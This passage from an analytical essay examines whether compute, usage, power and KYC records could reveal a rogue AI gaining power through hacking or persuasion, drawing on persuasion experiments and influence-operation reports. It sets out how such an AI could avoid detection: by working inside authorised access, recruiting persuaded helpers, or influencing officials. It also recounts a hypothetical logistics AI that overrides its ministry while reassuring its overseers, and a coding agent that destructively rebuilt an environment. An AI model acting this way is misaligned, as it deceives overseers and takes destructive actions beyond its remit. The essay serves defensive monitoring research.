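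Waiting for more evidence can also do harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive but that ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. Even a one-day wait would have been far too long for the agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour. In a survey reported in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026), 21% of companies could not stop runaway agent spending in real time. A hard spending limit would stop both a stuck agent and a rogue one, without anyone having to decide which it was.

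### What closer monitoring costs

If an analyst spent half an hour on each alarm, the 1,000 false alarms in the first example would take 500 hours, or more than 60 working days. The ten that remain after an independent second test would take five hours.

Overloaded analysts also make more mistakes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) treats undecided alerts and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift as failures that need measuring. Staff may dismiss a real warning because so many earlier ones were harmless, or they may add exceptions to the rule so that it stops firing. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist, so a rogue AI that used an exempted account might never set off the alarm.

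Investigating an alarm can also intrude on innocent people's privacy. Cloudflare's system can attach a verified name to every request, which makes it much easier to ask someone about a jump. The company is also building a tool to sort requests by subject, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge would make employees' personal use visible. They say a person running a private business on company time can look the same as one secretly moving data out through a model. An investigator may have to read what they wrote to tell them apart. Investigators using only the jump test could have to open the records of 1,000 innocent customers to find one rogue AI.

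Companies worry mainly about trade secrets. Compute records can reveal when a developer starts a large training run and roughly how much it is spending. Some cloud providers develop competing models, so their customers have good reason to limit what they share.

### Pooling records between providers

Pooled records could reveal an AI that uses a little compute from each of several providers. Bollinger and colleagues want structured data-sharing between companies that run AI infrastructure and independent monitors, because the companies with the best records are not the ones looking for signs of loss of control.

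Pooling alone does not improve the base rate. If ten providers each have a million accounts, and only one of those accounts is rogue, the jump test produces about 10,000 false alarms. Pooling helps when it adds a different kind of evidence, such as a victim's report of an attack from an address that one provider recognises. But a central database of names and usage would attract hackers, including an AI on the cyber route.

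Several methods could reduce how much the providers reveal to each other. Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection for comparing customer lists, though it would not connect accounts opened under different names. Secure multiparty computation, a related method, could add up a customer's use across providers without revealing each provider's figure. The providers would still have to agree which accounts belonged to the same customer, and a false figure from any one of them would make the total wrong.

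Johnston and colleagues used an automated, privacy-protecting system to compare how groups of people use Codex. All providers could use similar statistics to track how fast normal use is growing and set better baselines. The statistics could not identify one rogue account, because they are designed to hide individual accounts within groups.

Researchers have also proposed chips that keep private records of their jobs, so that a regulator could later check a claim about a job without seeing the code or data. Like telemetry, these records would not show whether anyone had approved the job.

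Providers could also release information in stages. They might first share only anonymous usage totals, then name an account if it failed two independent tests, and let an investigator read the text only if the customer could not explain the use. In the first example, this would reveal about 11 names instead of 1,000. But if the same cause could trigger false alarms on both tests, more than 300 innocent customers would lose their anonymity.

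## Would the same records reveal an AI that works by persuasion?

Mostly they would not. Compute records can reveal chips that somebody used without permission, but an AI that gains power by talking to people may have permission for all the computing it does. The argument has three steps:

1. A deployed model is supposed to hold conversations, so the records show approved work.
2. The conversations need little compute, and a customer or employer has already paid for it.
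3. A person whom the AI has persuaded can supply money, accounts or access under their own name.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. It is weaker for the third, because experiments have so far asked people only for small favours. A mass campaign run through fake accounts would be easier to notice, but mainly for social media companies and web hosts, whose records don't cover AI compute.

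### An authorised system inside an institution

Bollinger and colleagues' second threat model, institutional compromise, is a close match. An institution gives an AI system access to something important, such as military supplies or a power grid, and the system misuses or mishandles that access. In their example, a defence ministry lets a logistics system buy supplies and allocate budgets. The system starts rerouting supplies according to its own view of the threats, and it answers questions with explanations that satisfy its overseers. Within six months, the ministry depends on it too heavily to overrule it without disruption. Nobody discovers the harm until fighting breaks out and forward positions run short.

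This system never needs a chip from outside the institution and has no reason to copy its weights elsewhere. Bollinger and colleagues call infrastructure traces "less useful" here because all of the system's access is authorised. An investigator would instead have to judge whether the system still served the institution's interests. Public records might help a little, for example by showing that purchases are going to fewer suppliers or that contract changes are gradually widening what the system may do.

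Persuasion is one of four capabilities in this threat model, along with legitimate access, broad authority to make decisions, and the institution's growing dependence on the system. The system might hardly need to persuade anyone. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that people would let AI do things "because they got lazy". The threat model therefore supports a broader claim, that compute records reveal little about any AI whose power comes from authority people have given it.

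Whether a conversation counts as approved work depends on the AI's job. A general chatbot may talk to almost anyone about almost anything. A coding agent that started emailing members of a purchasing committee would be acting well outside its job, and its employer could find the emails in its logs. But the compute record would look much the same in both cases.

### Does stronger persuasion need much more compute?

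By the earlier estimate, one server could hold short conversations with a million people in a little over three weeks. Compute records would be more useful than this estimate suggests if changing people's minds required an enormous model or one that reasons for a long time.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are more persuasive. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

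A tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 points to the change in opinion. How developers refined a model after its main training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The newer version moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3, which took an estimated 12 times as much compute to train.

The experiments also show that a small model can become more persuasive without getting bigger. The researchers had a model with eight billion weights write at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

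Writing 12 replies with a model of eight billion weights takes about as much arithmetic as writing one reply with a model of 96 billion. That is about a quarter of what the largest open model in the study, with 405 billion weights, would need for one reply. However, the model that chose among the replies was a version of GPT-4o. The result shows that persuasion can take fairly little compute, but not that a small model on a laptop could match GPT-4o without help.

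Telling a model to use facts and evidence also made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) later found that the benefit of such an instruction depends on the model.

Newer models have since out-persuaded expert humans in quite short conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, the AI competed against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more.

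The AI's replies averaged 294 words and started in less than a second, so it probably did little or no hidden reasoning. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a similar length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. So its advantage seems to have come from giving people more information, which requires more text but not a bigger model.

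Even the longer replies need very little compute. A typical conversation had six or seven of them, totaling about 2,500 tokens. At the speed given earlier, 5,000 tokens a second, one server could write the AI's side of all 6,489 unrestricted conversations in the first two experiments in less than an hour.

Longer replies might still be a usable signal, but they would be hard to spot in total output. If an assistant that normally writes replies as short as the debaters' started writing five times as much in 1% of its conversations, its total output would rise by about 4%. Ordinary growth would add that much in nine or ten days if the provider's business were growing as fast as Epoch AI estimates the world's capacity to run agents is growing. The provider could compare reply lengths on political topics alone, but it would first have to sort the conversations by subject.

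The effects also fade, so an AI might need to persuade the same people again. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But even if an AI talked to a million people once a month for a year, writing all the replies would occupy one server for only about ten weeks.

These people had agreed to take part in a paid survey. An AI that had to find its own audience might have to start many conversations for each one that lasted long enough to matter, which would take more compute. An assistant that people already use every day would not have this problem.

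### What can a persuaded person supply?

A person whose opinion an AI has changed may still not help it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 14,779 adults in the UK talked to an AI and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

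The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so the finding that model size matters little for opinions might not apply to actions. However, the effect on signatures was broadly similar across the models tested. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A rogue AI might likewise get most of its help from sympathisers, who would have little reason to report it.

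AI can also persuade people to give money. In their last experiment comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The 21 pence is more than ten times the earlier estimate of the server rental cost for 20 replies. But the donations came from a small bonus people had just received, and they went to a well-known charity.

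Fraud provides evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that combined human staff with an AI chatbot. Its victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. The criminals' messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. Even $1,500 a day would pay for two eight-chip servers.

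No one in the experiments was asked to rent a server, lend a login or approve a budget for an AI. Those are much bigger favours than signing a petition, and most people would presumably refuse. But even if only one in 100,000 agreed, an AI that talked to a million people would have ten helpers, each able to pass an identity check using their real identity.

Persuasion may also go unreported because the people involved don't realise anything is wrong. In the experiments against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt it had lied. Someone who has followed bad advice may never connect the result with the conversation, whereas the owner of a stolen server can at least see a strange bill.

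### Would a mass campaign be easier to see?

The best objection to the argument is that, besides conversations, an AI trying to influence a whole country would need many accounts to reach strangers, software to post its messages, and a way to pay for advertising and web hosting. Each of these involves a company that keeps records and can close accounts.

Influence campaigns run by humans can accumulate many fake accounts and websites. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. One, aimed at Malaysia, managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Another, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts.

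The fake news sites left clear evidence that they were connected. Their operator had registered the web addresses within ten weeks and put all the sites on shared hosting, so investigators could link them to one account. On one day in September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

But this trail was in hosting records and published articles, and generating the articles took very little AI compute. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, which one server could generate in about 40 minutes if each had 1,000 words. A search for unexplained compute would have found nothing, because a customer had requested the articles through an ordinary Claude account.

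Usage records would probably have been most useful for detecting an operation in Bangladesh that rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Its software requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. A provider might notice 29 accounts with the same pattern of requests, even without reading the requests. Total volume would have been less helpful, since Anthropic counted only about 1,500 headlines and 300 stories.

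A persuasive AI also might not need fake accounts. OpenAI found that the popularity of the accounts posting AI-written material probably mattered more than the use of AI. Most of the operations in Anthropic's report reached few real people, and the widest audiences came from established state media. An AI assistant with millions of users would already have the audience most of these campaigns lacked, and an AI adviser inside a ministry might need to convince only a few officials.

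One case comes closer to persuasion through personal conversation. An operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used an AI agent to imitate a real activist on Telegram. The agent studied about 8,400 of the activist's posts and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. They thought they were talking to someone they knew, so the agent did not have to win the trust of strangers.

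### How developers found influence operations

Developers mostly describe finding influence operations through content, investigations and tips. Anthropic says people planning a campaign ask Claude to choose targets and write material, and that the company trains its systems to detect such requests. This sometimes lets the company stop an operation before anything appears on social media, but it cannot directly see what happens once the material leaves Claude.

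Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine operations. A research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner pointed Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user's return, which led to an operation in Kenya. Anthropic credits its internal detection systems for finding two others and its own investigations for the remaining five. It doesn't credit usage volume for any of the nine.

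OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says that an investigation of AI-generated social media posts uncovered a much larger operation built around a supposed research institute. ChatGPT had written posts promoting the institute's website, but it had not written the articles on the site, so even a complete record of ChatGPT use would have shown only part of the campaign.

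OpenAI saw even less of a Chinese operation it reported in February. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operation's own hardware. OpenAI learned about the operation from the text of those reports. The compute used to edit them would not have shown how large the operation was.

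Bulk requests are sometimes part of the pattern. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked for large batches of short comments, and the operator in Kenya asked for 50 posts at a time. A detector could look for such requests, but many honest marketing companies also ask for social media posts in batches. The Kenyan operator used the same method to advertise shops.

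Volume may still have played a part. Developers have good reasons not to publish their detection methods in full, and an "internal detection" could include a count of requests. OpenAI does not say what first drew its attention to the Chinese accounts. These cases also involve people who used AI for their own campaigns. If an AI were running a campaign for itself, no user would type in the plan, although the AI might reveal it in its reasoning or its messages.

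### The two routes compared

The table rates how likely each kind of record is to reveal an AI on each route. The ratings are rough judgements, because nobody has measured detection rates on real attempts by an AI to gain power.

| Evidence | Cyber route | Persuasion route |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Good if the AI uses chips without approval, because no job accounts for the work. Poor if it works inside an approved job. | Poor, because the conversations are approved and use little compute. |
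| Power measurements | Fair if the AI trains a large model or uses chips that should be idle. Poor if it runs inference among other inference. | Very poor, because its replies look like a server's normal work. |
| KYC checks | Fair if the AI invents a customer. Poor if it takes over a real account, until the provider contacts the owner. | Poor, because a willing helper is a real customer. Fair if the AI needs many invented ones. |
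| Signs of theft | Good, because a victim may find a break-in, a stolen key or a strange bill. | Very poor, because the owner agreed. Fair for fraud, if the victim complains. |

The cyber route is rated best when the AI takes something that belongs to someone else. Bollinger and colleagues report further signs suggested by the experts they interviewed, such as unauthorised new hardware. A spreading agent might also repair the weakness it used to break in, to keep other attackers out. Bollinger and colleagues know of no direct equivalent in the behaviour of human attackers.

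Detection can be slow even when the rating is good. In one of the criminal cases that Anthropic describes, hackers stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### When the difference disappears

Hacking can be as hard to see in compute records as persuasion if the AI uses compute it already has, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

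Bollinger and colleagues point out that an AI that already has access to an organisation's systems can skip the early stages of an ordinary attack, so there may be no malicious code or unauthorised entry to set off an alarm. They cite an Amazon coding agent that had to make a routine change and decided to delete and rebuild the whole environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. They say this did not trigger standard security alarms. Although the outage itself was obvious, more gradual damage might go unnoticed.

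Persuasion can also become visible if the AI uses its influence to get more compute. Bollinger and colleagues describe an authorised system that starts to acquire outside resources without permission, and want investigators to watch for this change. After that, the system could leave the same traces as any other AI gathering chips. They cite assessments that deployed systems could not yet make this change by themselves, but an employee persuaded by the AI could do much of the work of acquiring resources.

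The warning could come very late. Suppose an AI adviser spends a year winning the trust of a company's managers and then persuades one of them to rent 1,000 servers. If the manager has no authority to do this, the first bill, at about $750,000 a day, should attract attention. By then the AI may have allies who will defend the rental, and it may have influenced many smaller decisions that used no extra compute.

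If the manager does have the authority, the accounts may never show a discrepancy. A power meter could detect the extra load, and the provider could confirm who ordered it, but both records would match a signed approval. An investigator would then need to find the old conversations to learn how the manager came to approve the purchase. The company may no longer have those conversations if it deletes transcripts after a few months.
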